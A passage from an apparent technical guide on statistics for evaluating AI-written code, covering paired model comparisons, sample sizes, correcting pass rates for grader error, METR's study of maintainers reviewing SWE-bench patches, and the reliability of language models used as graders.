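Model A passes 76% of the 50 tasks and Model B passes 66%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 15 tasks on which the models had different results, because the other 35 don't favor either model. Its exact version is the sign test used for side-by-side comparisons, applied to tasks instead of votes. Model A passed 10 of the 15 tasks and Model B passed the other 5, which gives a p-value of about 0.30, so the ten-point lead is weak evidence that Model A is better.

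If two models' results differ on 15 tasks, one model must win at least 12 of them for a p-value below 0.05. If one model wins every task on which the results differ, at least six such tasks are needed to get below that threshold.

An approximate 95% interval for Model A's lead runs from −5 to 25 points. If the models had attempted two separate sets of 50 tasks with the same pass rates, the interval would run from −8 to 28. Using the same tasks narrows the interval because hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, and this shared difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

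*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and averaging can help on the 164 HumanEval problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 percentage points for a p-value below 0.05, while a paired comparison needs about 8. If the evaluators also average each model's scores over many answers to each problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points can be enough.

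Repeated attempts are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating one model's pass rate. Comparing models on the same tasks removes much of the variation between tasks. In most of the evaluations Wang examined, most of the remaining variation came from models' inconsistency across attempts at the same task, which averaging reduces. Extra attempts add little work when tests do the grading, but a person takes as long to grade each one as to grade a new task.

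### How many programs a comparison needs

The *power* of a study is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two models with true pass rates p₁ and p₂ and a separate sample of programs from each, a study has 80% power at the usual 0.05 threshold if the number of programs per model is about

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing a 70% pass rate from 80% takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 programs per model, and distinguishing 70% from 75% takes about 1,250. With only 50 programs per model, a study would detect the difference between 70% and 80% about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the pass rates are equal.

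Using the same tasks for both models reduces the number of programs to grade. Suppose only the better model passes on 15% of tasks and only the other passes on 5%, again a difference of ten points. About 155 tasks then give 80% power, which means grading 310 programs instead of 580. The reduction depends on how often the two models' results differ, which a pilot can estimate.

### What "95% confidence, 5% margin" covers

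Researchers often choose a sample size with a standard rule that promises 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error. The rule assumes a true rate of 50%, where sampling error is largest, and solves the textbook formula for n:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384

If the whole set contains only N items, the rule reduces this to 384 / (1 + 383/N).

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* used this rule to choose how many model answers two of its authors would both grade. They graded 237 answers to questions from a security course and 365 answers about vulnerable code. The rule gives exactly these sizes for totals of 612 and 7,200 answers, which match the study's 68 course questions and 800 code questions with nine answers each. Each question had nine answers because four models answered at two settings and a fifth at one.

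The margin applies to a simple share of the whole set, such as the share of all 612 answers that are correct, and is much wider for any part of the set. For example, the 237 course answers include about 26 for each model at each setting, so the margin for each of these groups is about 15 points.

The 5-point margin applies to the two graders' observed agreement, which is a simple proportion, but not to kappa. If chance agreement were 50%, the margin on kappa would be about 0.10.

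Most importantly, the margin leaves out grading error. The graders' kappas were 0.41 and 0.42, but the rule would have given the same sample sizes and 5% margin however much they agreed. After the senior author resolved the differences in how they applied the criteria, the graders divided the answers among themselves and scored them from 1 to 5. Checking whether their agreement had improved would require a second double-graded sample.

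If a grader tested bill-splitting pages without ever entering zero for the number of people, and 15% of the pages failed only on that input, a reported pass rate of 70%, plus or minus 5 points, would be about 15 points too high.

### Which tasks the rate describes

A pass rate can describe the tasks in the sample or a wider population of similar tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The two can need very different intervals, as the agent that solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified shows. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, its approximate 95% margins are:

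| What the score describes | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 500 tasks | ±2.9 points | ±0.9 points |
| A population of similar tasks | ±4.2 points | ±3.1 points |

Repeated runs can make the margin of error from run-to-run variation as small as the evaluator likes, but the margin from the choice of tasks can't fall much below 3 points without more tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power. Their calculation assumes the same 500 tasks, so an agent that is reliably two points better on those tasks might be no better on a different 500.

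Either margin can be right, as long as the evaluators state which they used. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested agents on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro, and it states that its intervals cover variation between runs on those tasks, not the choice of tasks.

Even the wider margin assumes that the evaluators drew their tasks at random from the population they want to describe, which they rarely do. METR considered only issues for which the original developer had written tests, and gave priority to those that people had finished fastest. It points out that such issues may be more clearly defined than most, and so easier for an agent. But both projects are large and mature, with strict standards for documentation and style, and a patch that falls short of those standards might be good enough for a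 small internal tool. These two effects push the pass rate in opposite directions, and a sample of these issues can't show which is larger.

Smaller choices about how to sample tasks can also bias a score. In Qiu's analysis, evaluators who gave every eligible project the same chance of selection underestimated the score on the whole benchmark by 3 to 4 points on average. Large projects such as Django supply many of the benchmark's tasks but were no more likely to be selected than small ones. Grading more tasks chosen in the same way would not have removed that error.

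## Correcting a pass rate for grading errors

If graders pass broken programs or fail working ones, a larger sample doesn't correct the pass rate. But evaluators who know how often their graders make each mistake can estimate what the pass rate would have been without those mistakes.

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly acceptable programs that a grader passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly unacceptable programs that the grader fails. Suppose a model writes 300 programs, 200 of them acceptable, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The grader passes 190 of the 200 acceptable programs and 20 of the 100 unacceptable ones. The observed pass rate is 210 out of 300, or 70%, while the true rate is 67%.

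In general,

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review its properties in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. For the grader above, the estimator gives a true pass rate of 0.50 / 0.75 = 67%. If specificity were 0.60, the same observed rate of 70% would imply a true pass rate of 0.30 / 0.55 = 55%.

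The table shows what a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 would report.

| True pass rate | Observed if specificity is 0.80 | Observed if specificity is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

Grading errors raise low pass rates and lower high ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a pass rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 80% for the grader with a specificity of 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and applies the estimator to language models that act as graders.

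Grading errors also make models look more alike. If two models have true pass rates of 50% and 90%, this grader would report a gap of 30 points instead of 40, and a grader with a specificity of 0.60 would report a gap of 22.

A comparison can also be wrong if one model's bugs are harder to spot. Suppose two models both have an observed pass rate of 70%, and the grader passes 95% of correct programs from each model but catches 80% of the first model's faulty programs and 60% of the second's. Their true pass rates are then about 67% and 55%, a 12-point difference that doesn't appear in the observed rates.

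The formula sometimes gives impossible answers. An observed rate of 15% with a specificity of 0.80 gives a true rate of −7%, because this grader would be expected to pass about 20% of programs even if none were acceptable. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, take such a result to mean that the error rates are wrong for the population being studied. In a small sample, it can also happen by chance.

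### What the correction does to the interval

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which also stretches the sampling error. For 70 passes out of 100 programs, the 95% interval depends on what the evaluator knows about the grader:

| Grader's error rates | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be zero | 60% to 78% |
| Sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.80, known exactly | 54% to 77% |
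| The same, estimated from 400 programs | 53% to 78% |
| The same, estimated from 40 programs | 49% to 88% |

The last two rows assume that half the programs used to estimate the error rates were acceptable. With 40 programs, the grader passed 19 of the 20 acceptable ones and failed 16 of the 20 unacceptable ones. These counts are so small that sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. The variance of the corrected pass rate therefore has three parts:

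variance = (A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

- A = observed × (1 − observed) / programs graded
- B = true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / acceptable programs used to estimate sensitivity
- C = (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / unacceptable programs used to estimate specificity

Grading more programs reduces only A. With 40 programs for estimating the error rates, the interval would still run from about 55% to 84% even if the grader judged an unlimited number of other programs.

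Rogan and Gladen's interval takes the square root of this variance and assumes a normal distribution. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, this interval is known to perform poorly. The intervals in the table use the version Lee and colleagues recommend, which adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group before calculating the error rates.

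A few observations can greatly affect a corrected rate, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study of the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive, so the test's estimated specificity was 0.969. The correction lowered the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from those 32 people.

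Evaluators can also calculate the interval by resampling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 61/70 and its specificity was 91/94. The study then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling whole papers and drawing new values for sensitivity and specificity. The interval is the middle 95% of the results, and it reflects both the choice of papers and the uncertainty in the model's error rates.

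### Known-answer programs

The most direct way to estimate graders' error rates is to hide programs with known verdicts among the ones they grade. A qualification test can estimate these rates before grading starts, but graders may be more careful during a test than on their 80th program of the week.

Unacceptable programs are fairly easy to find, because one reproducible failure is enough to reject a program. Evaluators can use programs in which earlier graders found bugs, or plant new bugs. It is harder to be sure that a program is acceptable, and the best candidates have passed thorough testing and several reviews.

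The known-answer programs should be about as hard to judge as the real ones. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. A grader might catch every page that fails to load but only half of those that lose a cent on certain bills. If the known-answer set contains mostly pages that fail to load, the estimated specificity will be too high, and so will the corrected pass rate. Using known-answer programs from a weaker model can have the same effect if their bugs are more obvious.

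The set doesn't, however, need the same pass rate as the real programs, because it measures sensitivity and specificity separately. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable programs, then using the results to decide how many more of each to add. For a model with a true pass rate of 90%, the grader in the example would need about five acceptable programs for every unacceptable one, because mistakes on acceptable programs would affect the pass rate most.

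A small set of unacceptable programs gives only a rough estimate of a grader's specificity. If a grader rejects all 20 programs in such a set, the exact 95% confidence interval for specificity still extends down to 83%.

Evaluators who combine two verdicts into one label need the error rates of the combined label. Suppose two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and make mistakes independently. If the label is "pass" only when both graders pass the program, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.96.

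### Why two graders' agreement isn't enough

Many studies already use double grading, but two graders' verdicts don't contain enough information to estimate error rates.

The two-by-two table has four counts, but only three can vary freely once the total is fixed. That is too few to determine the five unknowns, which are the true pass rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, describe the same shortfall for two medical tests and address it by supplying outside information about at least two of the unknowns.

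The DiagEval table shows how much room this leaves. If the two test engineers made their mistakes independently, either of these explanations fits all four counts exactly:

| | Engineers never fail working software | Engineers never pass broken software |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 77.5% | 86.4% |
| First engineer's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Second engineer's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.95 |
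| First engineer's specificity | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Second engineer's specificity | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Every true pass rate between 77.5% and 86.4% also fits, given a suitable mix of grading errors. Kappa is 0.73 in every case, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Even this range assumes that the engineers' mistakes are independent. If they tended to overlook the same bugs, some of the 520 cases that both passed could be broken without the table showing it, and the true rate could be below 77.5%. Ling and colleagues note that allowing for correlated mistakes adds two unknowns. That makes seven unknowns, and the table has only three free counts.

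### A third grader and the Dawid–Skene model

Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, such as pass–pass–fail. Seven of the pattern counts can vary freely, and there are seven unknowns: the true pass rate and two error rates for each grader. Lewis and Torgerson explain that this is enough to estimate all the unknowns, as long as the graders' mistakes are independent.

Two graders can also be enough if they judge two sets of programs with different pass rates, such as a strong model's and a weak model's. That gives six free counts for six unknowns. But this method assumes each grader is equally accurate on both sets, and it works badly if the pass rates are similar.

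Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced the standard method for larger groups, originally for doctors recording patients' histories. For pass-or-fail grading, it works like this:

1. Give each program a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each grader's verdicts with these labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and use the labels to estimate the pass rate.
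3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each program is acceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as labels, until the numbers stop changing.

The method can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to code. Suppose two graders pass a program and a more accurate grader fails it:

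| | If the program is acceptable | If it is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all programs | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the first grader passes it | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that the second grader passes it | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the third grader fails it | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| All four multiplied | 0.0098 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the program is acceptable is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two graders passed it. The first two graders pass many bad programs, and most programs in this example are bad, so their votes are weak evidence.

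The method's weakness is that it assumes graders make mistakes independently, given a program's true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. But some programs are harder to judge than others, and several graders are likely to miss the same subtle bug. Passonneau and Carpenter saw this pattern in annotators marking names in text, who tended to miss the same difficult ones.

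Suppose three graders check bill-splitting pages and none of them ever enters zero for the number of people. Of the pages, 55% are acceptable, 30% have bugs the graders look for, and 15% fail only with zero people. The graders can't tell the last group from acceptable pages. If each grader passes 95% of the pages in those two groups and 10% of the others, the Dawid–Skene model will estimate a true pass rate of 70% and a specificity of 0.90, while the real figures are 55% and 0.62.

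The model fits these verdicts perfectly, so the evaluator would see no sign of a problem in the results. Researchers have extended the model to allow for difficult items, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) points out that it is unclear whether verdicts alone can determine all the unknowns in these versions.

A known-answer page that fails only with zero people would expose the problem, because all three graders would pass it. This works only for blind spots the evaluator has thought of, so known-answer programs should include bugs from sources such as users' reports, as well as bugs graders have caught before.

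### METR's study of project maintainers

A March 2026 study by METR uses known-answer programs to correct human verdicts on AI-generated code. METR wanted to know how often project maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Agents using five models wrote the patches. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025).

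The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. Usually only one maintainer reviewed each patch, so the study doesn't show how often two would have agreed.

METR also included 47 of the original reference patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of noise in the reviews and divided every model's merge rate by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets a normalized score of 50%.

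On average, merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below test scores before this normalization and 24.2 points below afterward. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58%, a raw merge rate of about 23% and a normalized rate of about 34%.

Some of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the gap before normalization fell from 34.9 points to 23.8.

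The normalized gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect that person's standards as much as the quality of the patches.

METR also found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this evidence weak. The difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

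### How much the normalization can bear

Dividing by 68% is the Rogan–Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. Using the result to estimate how many patches are truly acceptable therefore assumes that maintainers reject 32% of acceptable patches and never accept an unacceptable one.

The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and its Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%. A raw merge rate of 34% could therefore be corrected to anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR states that its confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty.

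Including uncertainty about the baseline would make the variance of the normalized gap about two and a half times as large. METR gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap. The baseline has its own standard error of about 3.3 points, and the two combine to about 4.3, which gives an interval from roughly 16 to 33 points. The evidence that maintainers are stricter than the tests is still strong, but the size of the gap is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

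The assumption of perfect specificity is also doubtful. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 AI-written pull requests that maintainers of popular projects had merged, along with 5,044 human-written ones from the same projects. The AI-written ones had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. Some of those fixes may have been for problems no reviewer could reasonably have caught, but maintainers do merge some faulty code.

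Even a few wrongly accepted patches would lower the corrected pass rate. METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after normalization. If maintainers also accepted one in ten unacceptable patches, the corrected figure would be 51%.

The 68% sensitivity estimate may be wrong too, because METR measured it on human-written patches that had already been merged. The maintainers might have recognized some of them, which would make 68% too high for unfamiliar patches. The projects' standards may also have risen since the merge, in which case some of the rejections were correct and 68% is too low. Having a second maintainer review the same patches, or having the same maintainer review them twice, would help distinguish inconsistency from stricter standards.

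The normalized score is easier to defend as a comparison. A score of 50% means that maintainers accepted a model's work half as often as human work that their projects had already merged. This comparison doesn't assume perfect specificity, but it is still subject to the uncertainty in the 68%.

### Patches that failed the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 issues, and found one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. With only 27 issues, the confidence interval for that rate extends to about 18%. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they weren't a random sample.

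If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of the failing patches, the normalized gap would shrink from 24 points to about 22. At 18%, it would shrink to about 13 points. METR's own correction for the 3.7% also gives figures close to its main results.

METR defends its assumption partly by pointing out that people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests. OpenAI's 2026 audit weakens that argument. In 35.5% of the 138 difficult tasks it examined, the tests enforced specific implementation details and could reject working code. Those tasks are likely to make up a large share of any agent's failures.

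The research group Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of tasks in the whole benchmark are flawed, while OpenAI's audit implies at least 16.4%. Neither figure measures how many failing patches a maintainer would accept, because a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

### What the maintainers couldn't judge

METR lists several other limitations. The study covers part of one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

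The agents had only one attempt, which is the most important difference from ordinary work. Human developers usually revise a patch that needs changes after reading the review, and many of the AI-generated patches might have been mergeable after one round of comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested is more than a year old, so the results don't describe current agents.

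### Tests on every program, people on some

Human grading covers more of what matters than tests do, but it costs more. Evaluators can combine the two by running tests on every program and having people grade a random subset.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 pass the tests, and people grade a random 100:

| | Graders accept | Graders reject | Total in the subset | Total in the full set |
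|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 50 | 24 | 74 | 700 |
| Failed the tests | 2 | 24 | 26 | 300 |

The graders accept 52% of the subset. But 74% of the subset passed the tests, compared with 70% of all the programs, so by chance the subset is slightly better than the full set. To adjust for this, evaluators can take the acceptance rate in each row and weight it by the row's share of the full set:

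0.70 × 50/74 + 0.30 × 2/26 = 49.6%

The same calculation can take the form of a correction to the human result:

combined = human rate + λ × (test pass rate in the full set − test pass rate in the subset)

Here λ is 0.60, the difference between the acceptance rates in the two rows (68% and 8%), so the correction is 0.60 × (70% − 74%) = −2.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for language-model judges and calls it PPI++, an improved form of *prediction-powered inference*. If the tests did not predict human verdicts, λ would be close to zero and the correction would leave the human result almost unchanged.

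In this example, the 95% margin of error falls from about 9.8 points with human grading alone to 8.4 with human grading and tests combined. Graders working alone would have to judge about 137 programs instead of 100 to reach the same margin. The gain would be larger if the tests predicted human verdicts better.

Evaluators could instead treat the tests as an imperfect grader and use the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the subset, the tests pass 50 of the 52 programs that people accept, for a sensitivity of 0.96, but fail only 24 of the 48 that people reject, for a specificity of 0.50. The corrected pass rate is 43%, with a margin of about 19 points, which is wider than the margin from ignoring the tests. The margin is so wide because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.46, which greatly magnifies the uncertainty.

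The weighted method is therefore the better choice when the subset is random. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the error rates come from a separate set with a different share of acceptable programs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered methods can be biased in that case, while Rogan–Gladen remains valid if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

The subset should include programs that failed the tests, even though graders will reject most of them. If graders reject all of 20 randomly chosen failures, the upper end of the exact interval for the share of failures that are acceptable is 17%. Since 30% of the programs failed, counting the acceptable ones would add at most about five percentage points to the overall pass rate. Without those 20 verdicts, the evaluator would have to assume, as METR did, that none of the failures was acceptable.

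The combined estimate still treats the human verdicts as correct. If the graders have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the 49.6% corresponds to a true pass rate of 39%, and the margin grows from 8.4 points to at least 11. The graders therefore still need to grade some programs whose correctness is already known, mixed in with the 100.

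## Using a language model as one of the graders

To save time and money, evaluators often give part of the grading to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades or compares programs. They can use the model in three roles, and each needs a different check beforehand.

| Role | What the model does | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Second grader | Grades the same programs as one person | How well it agrees with each of several people, and how well they agree with each other, on the same programs |
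| Tie-breaker | Decides when two people disagree | How often it is right about disputed programs |
| Sole grader | Grades everything, while people check a subset | Its sensitivity and specificity, on programs that people grade without seeing its verdicts |

Agreement with the human graders is not a useful measure of a language model used as a tie-breaker. If one person passes a program and the other fails it, the model will agree with exactly one of them whatever it answers. To test the model, evaluators need disputes that someone has already settled with evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail.

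### Replacing one person out of several

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, made an early proposal for using a model as an extra grader. They took ten tasks that people had already done in earlier studies and gave them to six models, with the original instructions and a few worked examples. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure that allows for missing grades, for every pair of graders. These are averages for six of the tasks, using the three best models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro):

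| Question | Two people | A person and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is a summary of some code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a requirement describe a cause and its effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Did a code change resolve an automated warning? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

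The last question is the closest to grading a patch, and the models did worst on it.

Agreement between models takes very little effort to measure, and across the ten tasks, models tended to agree more with each other where they also agreed more with people (a rank correlation of 0.65). Ahmed and colleagues therefore suggest running several models first. If the models' alpha is above 0.5, a model can replace one person on every item. Otherwise, it should replace one person only on the items where it is most confident.

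Low agreement between models is a good reason not to use them as graders, since models that give conflicting grades can't all be right. High agreement is much weaker evidence for using them, because models, like people, can all miss the same problems. On conciseness, the models agreed closely with each other but hardly at all with people, who also hardly agreed with each other.

The proposal is to replace only one person because using two models would inflate the panel's agreement. In the table, alpha for whether a summary was complete was 0.40 between people, 0.41 between a person and a model, and 0.74 between models. A panel of one person and two models would average about 0.52 over its three pairs, which is higher than the 0.40 for three people only because the two models grade alike.

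Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a model could safely replace one person on seven of the ten tasks, because the panel's agreement did not change significantly. This test is easy to pass when the panel is large. Eleven people judged the variable names, so replacing one person affects only 10 of the 55 pairs of graders. Even a model that answered at random would lower alpha only from 0.52 to about 0.43, and with 40 variables a drop of that size could easily not be statistically significant.

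### Can a model tell whether code is correct?

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models to judge 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and some by the same models. Each model saw the function and its description but no reference solution, and could not run any code. The researchers compared the models' judgments with test results, after dropping problems whose tests accepted an empty or dummy function.

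GPT-4-turbo did best overall, but its kappa was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In Java, it passed 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones. Correcting a pass rate for these errors means dividing by the difference between those two rates, 0.22, which widens a margin of error of 5 points to about 23.

It also overstated the pass rate of its own Java functions by 41 points, compared with 19 to 35 points for those of the other models. This self-preference is negligible in size according to the paper's statistical test, but a difference of 6 to 22 points could easily change a ranking.

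The same study shows that testing a model on planted bugs can overstate its ability to catch wrong code. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both passed, and put one bug in each. Each model rejected at least 88% of the faulty versions. An evaluator relying on planted bugs would have put GPT-4-turbo's specificity near 0.9, but it was 0.50 on wrong Java functions that models had written. Some of the rejections may not reflect an understanding of the bug. When the researchers rewrote the correct functions without changing what they did, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

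SWE-Judge, a more elaborate judge built on GPT-4o mini, gave much better results (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*). It averages scores from several prompts. With one prompt, the model scores the code directly. With another, it judges whether the code is equivalent to a reference solution, and with another, it writes tests and predicts whether the code would pass them. The researchers chose the combination of prompts using ten human-graded examples from each data set.

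| Material | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: Python answers to programming questions | 0.257 | 0.241 |
| Zhou and colleagues: Python code for a card game | 0.305 | 0.351 |
| Zhou and colleagues: repair patches | 0.601 | 0.667 |
| Zhou and colleagues: code summaries | 0.155 | 0.046 |
| Crupi and colleagues: content of Java summaries | 0.81 | 0.58 |
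| Crupi and colleagues: content of Python summaries | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The first four rows give average kappas between individuals. The last two give alphas, and in those rows the model's figure measures its agreement with the median of three people's grades.

The strongest result for using a model to grade code comes from the 189 patches, which are apparently the ones from Le and colleagues' study. The developers in that study had the reference patch. SWE-Judge had a reference too, which probably explains much of its advantage over a judge that saw only a description. Because both had a reference, the model and the developers could both wrongly reject a valid patch that differs from it.

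The first two rows are less impressive than they look. With a kappa of 0.24, the model matches people who barely agree among themselves.

### Why comparing a model with a median favors the model

Because the average or median of several people's grades is more reliable than one person's grade, it is also easier to agree with.

Suppose half the variation in each person's scores comes from the programs and half is noise. Two people's scores then have a correlation of 0.50, but one person's scores have a correlation of about 0.65 with the average of six others. A model that graded exactly like a seventh person would also have a correlation of about 0.65 with that average. If a paper compared that with the 0.50 between two people, the model would seem better than the people it imitates.

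He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in three published data sets. The first, from Crupi and colleagues, has 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each. The second has 400 commit messages, the short notes developers attach to code changes, rated by six people. The third has 124 Java methods that nine students rated for readability. For each set, they used the model the original study had found best.

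Their remedy is a *held-out-human comparison*. They remove one person, compare that person's ratings with the median of the others, and repeat this for everyone. Each person's ratings are then compared with a median, as the model's are.

| What people rated | People with each other | Model with the median | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
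| Python summaries: content | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In the usual comparison, between the first two columns of figures, the model did better than people on the reasons for a change and on readability. Compared with the held-out person, it did worse on both, though by this measure the differences were too small to be statistically significant. The models also did worse on the conciseness and fluency of summaries in both languages, so people led in all nine comparisons.

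The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model is compared with the median of all the raters and the held-out person with the median of one fewer. He and colleagues therefore also treated the model as one more rater and compared it with each person individually. Again, people agreed better with each other than with the model in all nine cases, and only the readability result could plausibly be due to chance.

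### Contested items

A single agreement figure mixes easy items with hard ones. He and colleagues sorted each data set by how much the raters had disagreed, and almost half the commit messages turned out to be contested, meaning that scores on the scale from 0 to 4 differed by at least two points. The share was 45% for what had changed and 50% for why. For the question of why, the three groups looked like this:

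| Scores from the six raters | Share of messages | People with each other | GPT-4 with the median | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 21% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One point apart | 29% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points apart | 50% | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In the held-out comparison, GPT-4 leads people on the contested messages by 0.06, which is not statistically significant. Without that comparison, its lead would seem much larger, at 0.63 against 0.40 for people.

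Some of GPT-4's remaining lead could come from how the messages were grouped. The researchers called a message contested when these six raters had disagreed about it, so the raters' agreement on those messages was bound to look poor. GPT-4 played no part in the selection, so its score doesn't suffer in the same way. To separate selection from measurement, He and colleagues had three raters decide which messages were contested and used only the other three to measure agreement. GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03, and it kept a small but significant advantage only in the comparison with individual raters.

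The code summaries showed even more clearly that selecting contested items can make any rater whose ratings weren't used in the selection appear better than human raters. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in both languages. The researchers then put a person in the model's place and called a summary contested when the two remaining raters disagreed. That person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo, tested in the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

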